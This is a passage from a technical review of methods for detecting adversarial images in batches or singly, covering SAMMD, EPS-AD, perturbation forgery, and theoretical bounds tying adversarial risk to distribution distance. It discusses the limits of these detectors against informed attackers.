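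The amount of dependence is also unclear. To measure it, the team used the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a kernel-based score that is zero when two variables are independent. They built one dataset by running FGSM on the classifier's training images, and another by running Square four times on each test image. They drew two separate subsets of 500 images, computed the HSIC between them, and averaged over 100 repetitions. At a budget of 20/255, the scores were 13% and 14% higher than for clean images.

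These increases are weak evidence of dependence. Clean images drawn at random are independent, yet they also scored well above zero, which suggests that the estimator creates a positive baseline. As written in the paper, the estimator compares each image with itself, and this raises the baseline when the images in a set are less alike. Adversarial noise makes images less alike, so it can raise the scores even without dependence. Also, two random subsets from a pool of tens of thousands will seldom pair an image with another version of the same original.

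The practical harm was also small. The earlier version of the paper compared pairs of sets that both contained FGSM images, so every rejection was a false alarm. The original Gaussian test rejected 5.2% of the time, the Gaussian test with a tuned bandwidth 7.1%, and SAMMD 5.7%.

A defender never makes that comparison, because the reference set is always clean. If clean inputs arrive independently, a permutation threshold keeps its guarantee no matter how dependent the adversarial inputs are, because rejecting a batch that contains them is not a false alarm. Dependence threatens the false-alarm rate only when the clean inputs themselves are related, as with frames from one video. A wild bootstrap with a suitably large l would help in that case, but its false-alarm rate approaches α only as the samples grow, whereas a permutation test on exchangeable data keeps it at or below α at any sample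 size.

### What the experiments found

The main experiments used CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which contains house-number digits cropped from street photographs. Further experiments used Tiny-ImageNet, a larger collection of small photographs. The team ran the six attacks at eight budgets from 6/255 to 20/255. Apart from the one-step FGSM, the attacks took up to 20 steps of size ε/10. The team kept only adversarial images whose originals the classifier had labelled correctly.

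For each experiment, they tuned the kernel on 500 clean and 500 adversarial images, then tested it on 100 random subsets of the remaining images. They repeated the whole process 20 times. Most tests used sets of 500 images.

Gao and colleagues compared SAMMD with nine other tests. Two of them applied MMD to features from earlier per-input detectors. One used local intrinsic dimensionality, which describes how an input's neighbours are spread around it, and the other used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input lies from the centre of a class. Both rejected far more than 5% of clean batches, so the team dropped them. The team attributed the high rejection rates to the features' sensitivity to any perturbation. That can't be the whole explanation, because applying one fixed function to every image doesn't make two clean sets differ. A feature that depends on the other images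 in its set could make them differ.

SAMMD had the highest detection rate for every attack and budget when compared with the seven remaining tests. It also had the highest rate on smaller sets and on batches that mixed clean and adversarial images. Attacks on SVHN were easier to detect than attacks on CIFAR-10.

The paper presents most detection rates as graphs, but an earlier version gives some of them as numbers. The table below shows average detection rates from that version for one attack, at budgets up to 22/255, alongside false-alarm rates on clean SVHN images.

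| Test | What it compares | False alarms (SVHN) | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAMMD | semantic features | 5.3% | 100% |
| MMD-D | pixels, through a newly trained network | 3.7% | 100% |
| C2ST-L | average scores of a classifier trained to separate the two sets | 3.6% | 100% |
| C2ST-S | accuracy of such a classifier | 4.3% | 100% |
| ME | mean embeddings at a few optimised points | 2.2% | 100% |
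| MMD-O | pixels, Gaussian kernel with tuned bandwidth | 1.7% | 17.9% |
| SCF | embeddings at a few optimised frequencies | 2.2% | 8.8% |
| MMD-G | pixels, Gaussian kernel with fixed bandwidth | 1.5% | 7.1% |

The SAMMD kernel in that version also included a newly trained pixel network. Tuning the bandwidth helped mainly at large budgets. It raised the detection rate only from 6% to 10% at 16/255, but from 17% to 64% at 22/255. Several tests that learned from the data without using semantic features also reached 100%. So with 500 images per side, adversarial data could be plainly detectable from the pixels, and the fixed Gaussian kernel was what had prevented detection. Semantic features helped in the harder cases. In the final version, SAMMD still beat the two learned pixel kernels when they also used the wild bootstrap, so the improvement did not come from the resampling.

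These results show that MMD with a suitable kernel can detect adversarial data on CIFAR-10 with hundreds of images, but not that SAMMD would have caught the attack that defeated the original test. The attacks in the 2021 study, including its version of C&W, could make larger changes. An attack that uses the full budget of 6/255, the smallest in the study, changes an image by a Euclidean length of 1.30, nearly eight times the average for Carlini and Wagner's CIFAR-10 images.

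A defender may not know which classifier an attacker targeted. To check whether this matters, the team made PGD images against ResNet-18 and took the features from ResNet-34, then swapped the two. SAMMD still worked well with sets of 10 to 100 images at a budget of 8/255. They attribute this to transferability, the tendency of adversarial examples made for one classifier to fool others. But this was a fairly easy check, because the two networks share a design and were trained on the same images. A classifier with a different architecture or different training data might respond less to the attack.

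A more sensitive kernel also picks up more harmless differences. Liu and colleagues compared CIFAR-10's test images with CIFAR-10.1, a set that other researchers had collected later to match them. With about 1,000 images from each set for testing, the test rejected 32% of the time with the tuned Gaussian kernel and 74% with the neural-network kernel, even though no attacker was involved. Semantic features are also sensitive to subject matter. A clean batch with twice the reference set's share of trucks would shift the average features considerably, and the defender could not tell from the p-value that trucks were the cause.

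### Attackers who know about the test

Gao and colleagues also tested SAMMD against an informed attacker. They optimised images against the detector and the classifier together, so that the images would pass the test and still be misclassified. Only 61.34% of these images fooled the classifier, compared with 100% of ordinary adversarial images. SAMMD still detected the optimised images. The team concluded that evading the test makes an attack less effective.

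Images optimised against the detector alone fooled the classifier 89.08% of the time, more often than images optimised against both the detector and the classifier. This is hard to explain, since one would expect the opposite. The optimisation may have handled the two goals badly together, in which case a better attack on both might fool the classifier more often.

The team defends the result by arguing that the kernel's final parameters don't exist until the attacker has submitted the images, because SAMMD tunes them on part of the batch under test. An attacker can only target a stand-in with fixed parameters, as the experiment did, and the real kernel then adapts to the submitted images.

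This is a real but modest obstacle, because only three numbers change from batch to batch. The features, which supply most of the test's power, come from a fixed classifier that a white-box attacker knows completely. An attacker who knows both distributions could also estimate the three numbers, because Liu and colleagues' convergence result implies that, with enough data, tuning leads to the best kernel for those distributions. *Adversarial Attack and Defense for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* examined the wider problem in 2022 and found that attacks can make two-sample tests fail. It also found that combining several tests was not a sufficient defence, because one attack could target them all. The paper proposes training the kernel against such attacks in advance, which is different from retuning it afterwards.

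Retuning also uses up data. If half of a batch goes into choosing the kernel, only the other half contributes to the test, and the main term in the power formula falls by about 29%. The tuning half has to contain enough adversarial images to show what distinguishes them. In the main experiments it held 500, all from the same attack as the images under test, so the defender effectively had 1,000 suspect images. A batch of 20 would leave ten images for tuning and ten for testing. Small batches are difficult even apart from this loss of data. Zhou and colleagues later found that MMD on semantic features detected 91% of adversarial batches of 100 images but only 59% of batches of 20.

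## Scoring one input by perturbing it many times (2023)

A two-sample test has almost nothing to average when it is given a single input. Adding random noise to that input many times and recording a network's output for each noisy copy can provide more data. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) used this idea in *Detecting Adversarial Data by Probing Multiple Perturbations Using Expected Perturbation Score* to build a detector that judges each input separately. The detector still uses MMD, but applies it to the output of a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step.

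### Earlier detectors that added noise

Two papers from 2019 had used noise in a similar way, with the classifier's response as the signal. In *The Odds are Odd*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) worked with log-odds, the classifier's output for some other class minus its output for the class it predicted. They added noise to an input many times and measured how far the log-odds rose on average. Noise should barely change the log-odds for a clean image, but it partly undoes an attack, so the log-odds for an adversarial image move back towards the true class. The researchers standardised these shifts for each pair of classes and flagged an input when any shift passed a threshold, set so that about 1% of clean images would exceed it.

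On CIFAR-10, this test caught 94% to 99% of PGD images made with a budget of 8/255 and flagged 0.2% to 1.4% of clean ones. Roth and colleagues found that the adversarial images were slightly farther from the nearest class boundary than the clean ones, so closeness to a boundary doesn't explain why noise changes their classification. They concluded that the true class surrounds an adversarial image in most directions, and that random noise therefore tends to move the image back towards that class.

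An attacker who optimised images to survive the noise cut the detection rate to between 71% and 81%. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), an evaluation of several defences, notes that later white-box attacks exposed flaws in the test.

*Model-Agnostic Adversarial Detection by Random Perturbations* (Huang, Wang and Wang, 2019) measured how much the classifier's confidence varies under noise, which requires no access to the network's internals. Both methods depend on the classifier's response, and so does the noise test in USAD, which uses the covariance of the classifier's features. Zhang and colleagues used a diffusion model instead, so their statistic does not depend on which classifier the attacker targeted.

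### The score of an image

The score of a density p at a point x is the gradient of its logarithm, ∇ₓ log p(x). For an image, the score has one entry per pixel value and points in the direction that raises the log-density fastest. For a single number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the score is −(x − μ)/σ², which is zero at the mean and grows in magnitude as x moves away. In *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that on CIFAR-10 the norm (length) of the score rises as the attack's budget grows from 0 to 8/255.

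The density of images is very hard to estimate, partly because it has to integrate to 1 over all possible images. The score avoids this requirement because multiplying a density by a constant only adds a constant to its logarithm, which leaves the gradient unchanged.

A diffusion model provides an estimate of the score as a by-product of its training. The developers take a clean image x₀ and mix in noise,

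xₜ = γₜ x₀ + σₜ z,

where z is standard normal noise. The step t runs from 0 to 1,000, and as it grows, γₜ falls from 1 towards 0 and σₜ rises from 0 towards 1. The network receives xₜ and t and learns to predict z. Let pₜ be the distribution of images noised to step t. *TASER* (2026) gives the formula that converts the predicted noise ẑ into an estimate of the score of pₜ:

s(xₜ, t) = −ẑ(xₜ, t) / σₜ.

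The minus sign is there because the noise carried the image away from the clean ones, and the score points back towards them.

The score suits detection because it discounts the ways in which clean images normally differ. Suppose images vary only in overall brightness, with a standard deviation of 50 levels, and fine speckle, with a standard deviation of 1, and that the two are independent and normally distributed. An attack adds 5 levels of speckle. Two clean images typically differ by about 70 levels, nearly all of it brightness, so the attack hardly affects the distance between images. But the score divides each displacement from the mean by the variance in its direction. A typical brightness displacement of 50 becomes 50/2,500, or 0.02. Speckle has a variance of 1, so a typical speckle displacement stays at 1 and the attack's stays at 5.

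### Why one score is unreliable

Yoon and colleagues observed in 2021 that clean images usually have smaller score norms than adversarial ones. Zhang and colleagues started from this observation and checked it on a random sample of 200 clean and adversarial images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. At every noise step, most of the clean images had smaller norms, but the clean and adversarial ranges overlapped heavily.

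They measured detection by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial image gets a higher value than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The attack was a version of FGSM that limits the Euclidean length of the change to each image. On CIFAR-10, the norm of a single score had an AUROC of 0.989 at noise step 5, 0.759 at step 50 and 0.622 at step 100.

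The two-direction example shows why steps with high noise lose the signal. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 10 raises the speckle variance from 1 to 101. The attack's contribution to the score shrinks to 5/101, or about 0.05, while a clean image's score in that direction typically has a size of 0.1. The attack therefore falls from five times the normal variation to half of it.

Very low steps can also fail, probably because the density there changes so sharply between neighbouring images that the network estimates it badly. The best single step was 5 on CIFAR-10 and 20 on ImageNet, and a defender could find the best step only by trying known attacks.

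### The expected perturbation score

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to average over many noise levels. They define the expected perturbation score (EPS) of an input x as

S(x) = E_{t∼U(0,T)} ∇ₓ log pₜ(x),

where E is the average over steps t spread uniformly between 0 and a last step T. The definition evaluates each density at x itself. In practice, as Zhang and colleagues show in their slides, they evaluate the network at noisy copies of x. The full detector, EPS-AD, works like this:

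1. For each step t from 1 to T, make a noisy copy xₜ = γₜ x + σₜ z with random noise z. T is 20 for CIFAR-10 and 50 for ImageNet.
2. Feed each copy and its step number to the diffusion model and convert the output into a score.
3. Average the T scores. The result, S(x), has as many entries as the image, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10.
4. Compute S in the same way for a reference set of clean images.
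5. Compute the MMD between the single S(x) and the reference set's values, and flag x if the MMD is too large.

This uses only the first few of the model's 1,000 steps. With the usual noise schedule, the noise has a standard deviation of about 10 brightness levels at step 20 and 22 at step 50, so the noisiest copies look grainy but keep their content.

To support the method, the paper proves a theorem about a simplified case. It assumes that clean images follow a normal distribution with the same variance σₓ² in every direction, and that an attack adds a fixed vector ε. Then

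- for a clean input, S(x) follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ_S² in every direction;
- for an adversarial input, S(x) has the same variance and mean −μ_S,

where μ_S is the average over t of ε/(γₜ²σₓ² + σₜ²), and σ_S² is the average of 1/(γₜ²σₓ² + σₜ²). The difference between the EPS of two clean inputs therefore has mean zero, and the difference between a clean and an adversarial one has mean μ_S. Good detection needs a large μ_S and a small σ_S², but both shrink as the noise grows. Zhang and colleagues argue that this makes any single step a delicate choice and that averaging gives a more stable result.

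The theorem shows that the two means differ, but not why EPS should work better than raw pixels. If every direction has the same variance, the score is only a shifted and rescaled copy of the input. When pixel values lie between −1 and 1, μ_S/σ_S is at most ε/σₓ, which is already the ratio in the raw pixels, so the diffusion model adds nothing under this assumption. Its advantage on real photographs must come from what the assumption leaves out, such as clean images varying a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others.

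### MMD with a batch of one

With only one test input y, Zhang and colleagues use the biased MMD estimate. The only part that varies with y is −(2/n) Σ k(S(xᵢ), S(y)), where the xᵢ are the n reference images. The estimate is therefore an outlier score, as it is with raw pixels, but it now ranks an input by how dissimilar its EPS is, on average, to those of clean images.

The kernel has the same form as the one in SAMMD, but its semantic features come from a new network that takes S(x) as input. Zhang and colleagues trained this network and the other kernel parameters on 10,000 clean and 20,000 adversarial images, half of the latter from FGSM and half from its Euclidean version, all with a budget of 1/255. They then kept the kernel fixed for every other attack and budget. The kernel in EPS-AD therefore learns from examples of an attack, although the diffusion model doesn't.

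### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The experiments covered 12 attacks at budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. Iterative attacks took five steps of size ε/5. Each AUROC figure came from 500 clean and 500 adversarial images.

The team compared its method with four earlier per-input detectors. Kernel density (KD) estimates how common an input's features are among training images. Gao and colleagues had tried the next two, local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) and the Mahalanobis distance (MD), as features for a batch test. LiBRe uses a Bayesian neural network, which represents uncertainty about its weights. In the main comparison, the team trained KD, LID and MD on the same attack used to test them, which favours these three baselines.

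The table gives the AUROC on ImageNet at a budget of 4/255, with a ResNet-50 as the classifier. The last column is for the version of BIM that limits the Euclidean length of the change.

| Detector | FGSM | PGD | BIM | C&W | AutoAttack | BIM (Euclidean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KD | 0.710 | 0.972 | 0.980 | 0.941 | 0.932 | 0.978 |
| LID | 0.891 | 0.975 | 0.981 | 0.953 | 0.958 | 0.982 |
| MD | 0.879 | 0.977 | 0.984 | 0.961 | 0.952 | 0.983 |
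| LiBRe | 0.989 | 0.953 | 0.927 | 0.904 | 0.872 | 0.921 |
| Norm of one score | 0.983 | 0.897 | 0.721 | 0.897 | 0.915 | 0.676 |
| Norm of EPS | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.922 | 0.998 | 0.994 | 0.717 |
| EPS-AD | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

On CIFAR-10 at the same budget, EPS-AD reached at least 0.999 against every attack. But that dataset left little room for improvement, since the norm of a single score already reached at least 0.967 against these six attacks.

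The advantage was larger when the attacker had targeted a different classifier. Zhang and colleagues trained the baselines with ResNet-50 and tested them on images made against ResNet-101. For PGD, KD fell from 0.972 to 0.600 and MD from 0.977 to 0.770, while EPS-AD stayed at 1.000.

EPS-AD also worked with a diffusion model that had not been trained on the dataset under attack. Using a model trained on ImageNet to detect attacks on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 changed the AUROC by less than 0.01 for 11 of the 12 attacks and improved it for the other. This is encouraging for defenders who can't train their own model, but both datasets consist of everyday photographs, so the result is weak evidence about other kinds of images, such as medical scans.

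With sets of 100 images instead of 500, EPS-AD's AUROC stayed at 1.000 on ImageNet and 0.999 on CIFAR-10. The results for the two norm-based detectors changed slightly even though they use no reference set, so the set size must have determined the number of test images as well. That makes it hard to say how few reference images EPS-AD needs.

### Where the improvement comes from

The paper's results suggest that the trained kernel contributes at least as much to EPS-AD's performance as the averaging, which the paper credits. On ImageNet at a budget of 1/255, the norm of one score gave an AUROC between 0.52 and 0.57, depending on the attack. Averaging over 50 steps raised this only to between 0.55 and 0.69, which for most attacks is below KD, LID and MD. EPS-AD scored between 0.95 and 1.00. Part of this improvement comes from using the direction of the EPS as well as its length, and part from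 training on adversarial images with this same budget.

The diffusion model also matters. When Zhang and colleagues gave the kernel raw images instead of EPS, the AUROC on ImageNet fell to about 0.71 at both 2/255 and 4/255. Adding noise to the inputs, the step the method is named after, contributed least. Leaving it out at 1/255 lowered the AUROC by 0.019 on average and by 0.048 at most.

Zhang and colleagues describe their method as insensitive to the number of steps. That is true only above a minimum, as their results on ImageNet for the Euclidean version of FGSM at 4/255 show:

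| Noise step (last step for EPS) | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm of one score | 0.479 | 0.717 | 0.853 | 0.883 | 0.731 | 0.596 |
| Norm of EPS | 0.225 | 0.437 | 0.622 | 0.748 | 0.819 | 0.819 |
| EPS-AD | 0.511 | 0.566 | 0.691 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 0.993 |

With ten steps or fewer, EPS-AD did worse than the norm of one well-chosen score. Its performance hardly changed beyond 20 steps, whereas the single score lost most of its signal. On CIFAR-10, EPS-AD still scored 0.987 with all 1,000 steps. Averaging thus protects against choosing too many steps, but not too few.

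### Training on forged noise

Running a diffusion model 50 times per image is slow, so Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery*, instead train an ordinary network to recognise adversarial noise. They fit a normal distribution to 1,000 samples of noise from one common attack, FGSM. For each training batch, they randomly shift the distribution's mean and covariance and draw new noise from it. They keep the noise only around edges in the prominent parts of the picture, add it to half of the clean images, and train the network to tell the altered images from the clean ones.

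They argue that all attacks with the same kind of limit produce similar noise distributions, so varying one attack widely enough will cover the rest. This similarity follows almost automatically from the limit on the noise, and it doesn't guarantee that a detector trained on one kind of noise will recognise another. The experiments are better evidence, since detectors that started from different attacks on CIFAR-10 all had an AUROC above 0.99 against attacks they had not seen.

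On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, at a budget of 4/255, Perturbation Forgery scored between 0.986 and 0.994 against eight attacks. EPS-AD scored between 0.992 and 1.000 and was ahead on six of the eight. The methods differed much more in speed. Perturbation Forgery took 4.85 seconds for 100 images, while EPS-AD took 396.81 seconds, about 80 times as long.

Two detectors from 2026 use CLIP, a network that represents images and text in a shared space. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) reports that attacked images gather in one region of that space and uses text prompts to mark the region. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a detector trained on PGD images that still performs well against C&W and AutoAttack. Like Perturbation Forgery, both detectors classify each input as clean or adversarial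 without a diffusion model.

### Cost, informed attackers and false alarms

On one RTX 3090 graphics card, EPS-AD took 0.043 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 2.4 seconds per ImageNet image. The baselines needed less than 0.07 seconds on either dataset. Halving the width and height of the ImageNet images cut the time to 0.78 seconds and lowered the AUROC against the Euclidean version of FGSM only to 0.999. The defender can compute the reference set's EPS once and store it, but every new input needs 20 or 50 passes through the diffusion model.

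The diffusion model also determines what the detector can detect. EPS measures how unusual an image is, but not whether the classifier gets it wrong, so sensor noise or heavy compression might also raise the statistic, much as random noise lowered image probabilities in PixelDefend. EPS-AD also performs poorly against attacks that themselves use diffusion models, as Wang and colleagues found and Zhou and colleagues note.

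On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues tested an informed attacker that tried both to fool the classifier and to keep the MMD low. As the attacker put more weight on evasion, the AUROC fell from 1.000 to 0.915. At the highest weight, only 4% of the attacks fooled the classifier, compared with 96% at zero weight. They interpret this as robustness, since evading the detector ruins the attack. A better attack might achieve both goals, because five steps, the default in these experiments, is very few for optimising two goals. Detecting single adversarial inputs is also known to be nearly as hard as classifying them correctly, which is another reason for caution.

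A detector with an AUROC of 0.915 can also miss many adversarial images when few false alarms are allowed. If the values for clean and adversarial images followed normal distributions with equal spread, a defender who accepted false alarms on 5% of clean images would catch about 62% of the adversarial images, and one who accepted them on 1% would catch about 35%.

A working detector needs a threshold, which AUROC does not, and Zhou and colleagues point out that per-input detectors such as EPS-AD don't explicitly control the false-alarm rate. A permutation test can't give a useful guarantee for EPS-AD as published, because the evaluation only ranks images and never sets a rule for rejecting them. Defenders could add a rule by setting aside clean images that weren't used to train the kernel, computing the statistic for each, and flagging a new input only if its value ranks near the top. Song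 and colleagues' p-values allow the same approach for PixelDefend. If new clean inputs are exchangeable with the ones set aside, this caps the average false-alarm rate at the chosen level. To limit false alarms to one in a thousand clean inputs, the defender would need at least 999 set-aside images and a detector that still catches attacks at such a strict threshold.

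## Why a successful attack shifts the distribution

The results for SAMMD and EPS-AD come from experiments with particular attacks. Grosse and colleagues made a more general claim in 2017, that adversarial examples necessarily follow a different distribution from clean data. Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues (2025), in *One Stone, Two Birds*, prove a version of this claim that also gives the size of the difference. They use the result to motivate DAD, a defence that denoises flagged batches, and to explain why batch tests have held up against informed attackers. The theorem is correct but only partly supports that explanation.

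### The risk bound

Let P be the distribution of clean inputs, Q the distribution of adversarial ones, h the classifier, and f the function that gives every input its true label. The clean risk is the probability that h and f disagree on an input from P. The adversarial risk is the same probability for an input from Q. The theorem is

adversarial risk ≤ clean risk + d₁(P, Q).

Here d₁ is the L1 distance, the integral of |p(x) − q(x)| over all inputs x, where p and q are the densities of P and Q. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 2 when they don't overlap.

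The theorem assumes that a perturbation within the budget never changes the true label. Suppose instead that an attacker could turn every handwritten 3 into a real 8 and every 8 into a real 3, and that the old labels still counted as correct. If the two digits were equally common, the altered batch would follow the same distribution as a clean one, yet a perfect classifier would be scored wrong on every image.

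*DDAD* (2025), an earlier preprint of the paper, words the assumption so broadly that it seems to cover every possible image. Taken literally, the assumption would force all images to share one label, because a chain of tiny changes can turn any image into any other. The proof requires only that a single function f gives the right labels for both the clean and the adversarial inputs.

### Proof through the inputs the classifier gets wrong

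The proof in the preprint bounds an integral over the two densities. A shorter one uses B, the set of all inputs that the classifier gets wrong:

1. The clean risk is P(B), the probability that a clean input falls in B.
2. Because f is also right about adversarial inputs, the adversarial risk is Q(B).
3. The total variation distance TV(P, Q) is the largest value of |Q(A) − P(A)| over all sets of inputs A. Since B is one of those sets, Q(B) − P(B) ≤ TV(P, Q).

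Therefore

adversarial risk ≤ clean risk + TV(P, Q).

Total variation is half the L1 distance, so this bound is tighter. The L1 distance adds up the gap between the densities wherever they differ. Both densities integrate to 1, so half of that gap comes from inputs that are more common under Q and half from inputs that are more common under P. Only the first half can raise the error rate. (Some papers, including the one by Sriperumbudur and colleagues, use the name "total variation" for the full L1 distance, so their values are twice as large.)

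The factor of two can decide whether the bound is useful. With a clean risk of 5% and an L1 distance of 1, the original theorem caps the adversarial risk at 105%, which rules nothing out because risk can't exceed 100%. The version with total variation caps it at 55%. The shorter proof also works for any number of classes, whereas the published theorem covers only two.

Much of this was already known in domain adaptation, the study of classifiers trained on one distribution and applied to another. Feng and Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, derive the same inequality with total variation and one extra term, the probability that the two distributions' labelling functions disagree. Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues present the absence of an extra constant as their advance over this literature, but if perturbations leave labels unchanged, Feng and Tian's extra term is zero and the theorem follows directly.

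### What 5% and 95% error imply

The inequality also implies that the total variation between the clean and adversarial distributions is at least the adversarial risk minus the clean risk. If a classifier is wrong on 5% of clean inputs and 95% of adversarial ones, the two distributions must differ by at least 0.90 in total variation, out of a maximum of 1, or 1.80 in L1 distance.

Flagging exactly the inputs in B would catch 95% of adversarial inputs and flag 5% of clean ones. If the defender rejected every batch of ten with five or more inputs in B, they would reject fewer than one clean batch in 10,000 and miss fewer than one fully adversarial batch in 100,000.

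An attack that barely changes any image can still produce a very different distribution, as measured by total variation, because total variation doesn't depend on how far inputs move. It compares only how much probability each distribution assigns to each set of inputs, so moving every image by a thousandth of a brightness level can take it from 0 to 1 if no clean image has the resulting pixel values. If the C&W images in the 2017 CIFAR-10 experiment fooled an accurate classifier nearly every time, their distribution was close to the maximum total variation distance from the clean data, yet the MMD test on raw pixels failed to detect the difference with 10,000 images.

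The theorem's lower bound on total variation is smaller for a classifier that resists attack. With 10% error on clean data and 40% on adversarial data, the bound is only 0.30.

### The labels the defender lacks

The set B shows that an excellent test exists, but the defender can't run it. Deciding whether an input belongs to B requires comparing the classifier's answer with the true label, and the defender is using the classifier because they don't know the true labels.

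The defender can't estimate total variation by searching over all sets either. Two samples of photographs normally share no images, so the set of images in the batch contains all of the batch and none of the reference sample. The naive estimate of total variation is therefore 1, even if both samples are clean. Sriperumbudur and colleagues note that such estimates do not always converge to the true value as the samples grow. Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues switch from L1 distance to MMD for this reason.

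One way around the problem is to allow fewer sets. *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) uses a distance based on classifiers, which can be estimated from unlabelled samples. In the version that Feng and Tian give, each set contains the inputs on which two classifiers from a chosen family disagree. If d is the largest difference in probability over these sets, then

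adversarial risk ≤ clean risk + d + λ,

where λ is the smallest sum of clean and adversarial risk that any one classifier in the family achieves.

Suppose the family includes a second network that is wrong on 5% of the clean inputs and 15% of the adversarial ones. Then λ is at most 0.20, and in the 5%/95% example d is at least 0.70. The defender could look for this difference without labels by checking how often the two networks disagree. But this requires a second network that the attack doesn't fool, and an attacker who knows about that network can target both.

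### Detecting single inputs and classifying them

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves a general version of this link between detecting attacks and resisting them. It applies to detectors that judge one input at a time and is not limited to pairs of networks.

A detector, in this setting, is a classifier that may also reject an input. It is robust for a clean input x at budget ε if it labels x correctly and, for every altered copy within ε of x, either rejects the copy or labels it correctly. From any such detector, Tramèr constructs a classifier that never rejects and is robust at ε/2, with an error rate no higher than the detector's:

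1. Run the detector on the incoming input x̂. If it returns a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and use the label of that input.

Suppose an attacker made x̂ by moving x at most ε/2. If the detector rejects x̂, the search will succeed, because x itself is in range and the detector accepts it. Whatever the search finds is within ε/2 of x̂ and so within ε of x. The detector correctly labels everything it accepts at that distance, so the answer is right. Similarly, a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

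The search in step 2 is intractable when the detector is a neural network, so this construction does not give a practical classifier. It is useful for checking claims about detectors. If a detector is robust on 90% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, then there is a slow classifier that is robust on 90% at 4/255. The best classifier at the time was robust on about 79%.

Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and the results reported for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known. The log-odds test by Roth and colleagues was one of the two exceptions, with results that implied a robust accuracy of at least 66% at 4/255, below the best classifier's. Tramèr attributes most of the implausible results to evaluations that didn't include adaptive attacks. In one evaluation on MNIST, the attack budget was larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest digit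 of another class, so an attack could change the true label.

The reduction doesn't prove that robust detection is impossible. People can recognise slightly altered images, so robust classifiers presumably exist. Calling detection "nearly as hard" as classification also depends on a judgement that unlimited computation at classification time wouldn't make robust classifiers much easier to build. Tramèr notes that adversarial training, which trains a classifier on adversarial examples, already reaches 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, which suggests that the limit is data rather than computation. Results for defences with mathematical guarantees also closely match the predicted factor of two: the best certified classifier was robust on 39% of CIFAR-10 images at 4/255, and a certified detector on 37% at 8/255.

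### What a batch test promises instead

Tramèr's argument assumes that

- each input gets its own verdict;
- the detector withstands every perturbation within the budget, not just those that known attacks produce;
- the measure of perturbation size is a true distance, so that two steps of ε/2 never add up to more than ε;
- rejecting a clean input counts as an error;
- the resulting classifier may use unlimited computation.

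A batch test guarantees only a limit on the false-alarm rate for clean batches. It has no guaranteed minimum power against any attack, so it does not yield a robust classifier. Accepting a batch also does not show that every image in it is clean. A batch of 100 images that includes one adversarial image will usually pass, so the label that step 2 relies on could be wrong.

The reduction would apply again to a stronger claim about a batch test. Suppose a test accepted nearly all clean batches and, among altered batches within ε of a clean one, rejected every batch in which the classifier mislabeled more than 10% of the inputs. Given a batch altered by up to ε/2, one could search nearby for a batch that the test accepts and use the classifier's labels for it. At least 90% of those labels would be correct. So a claim that a batch test withstands every possible attack deserves as much suspicion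 as the same claim about a per-input detector.

Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, study defences that only need to flag adversarial inputs at a different rate from natural ones. They note that Tramèr's reduction doesn't apply to their setting, in which attackers may also send arbitrary inputs and everyone has limited computing power. They construct an example in which the distributions differ but no practical test can tell them apart.

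Each natural input in the example contains a public encryption key, a bit, and an encrypted copy of that bit. Anyone can encrypt with this key, but decrypting requires a secret key. The correct label is the encrypted bit, so a classifier can read the label from the unencrypted copy. The attacker replaces that copy with a random bit, which makes the classifier wrong half the time. The two bits always match in natural inputs but differ in half of the attacked ones, so the total variation is 0.5, equal to the increase in error. Detecting this difference would require breaking the encryption. The task is artificial, and attacks on images may leave much more visible traces, but the example shows that a large total variation alone doesn't guarantee that any feasible test will detect the attack.

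### Does evading the detector weaken the attack?

Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues argue that to get past the detector, an attacker must bring the adversarial distribution closer to the clean one. Their theorem limits the adversarial risk when the distance between the two distributions is small, so evading the detector makes it harder to fool the classifier. The result for SAMMD seems to fit, since only 61.34% of the images that Gao and colleagues optimised against both the detector and the classifier fooled the classifier.

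The argument would hold if the detector measured total variation. It also holds for a defender who knows the true labels and counts the classifier's errors, because no attacker can pass that test and still cause many errors. But these detectors measure MMD under a particular kernel, and a small MMD doesn't show that two distributions are close in total variation. For a Gaussian kernel, or any other kernel whose values never exceed 1, MMD is at most the L1 distance, so a large MMD does show that the distributions are far apart in total variation, as *Which Spaces can be Embedded in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces?* (2023) points out.

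Two distributions can have a small MMD even when the total variation between them is large. If clean inputs are drawn uniformly from the even numbers from 0 to 98, and adversarial inputs from the odd numbers from 1 to 99, the total variation is 1, and the last digit is enough to tell them apart. But under a Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth of 10, MMD² is only about 0.0002. With 100 numbers in each sample, chance alone typically moves the estimate by about 0.01, which is some fifty times larger. An attacker who only has to keep the MMD low can therefore leave the L1 distance large, in which case the theorem puts no useful limit on the damage.

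The theorem sets a minimum distance between the distributions of whole inputs, but that distance can shrink, even to zero, once a network has reduced the inputs to semantic features.

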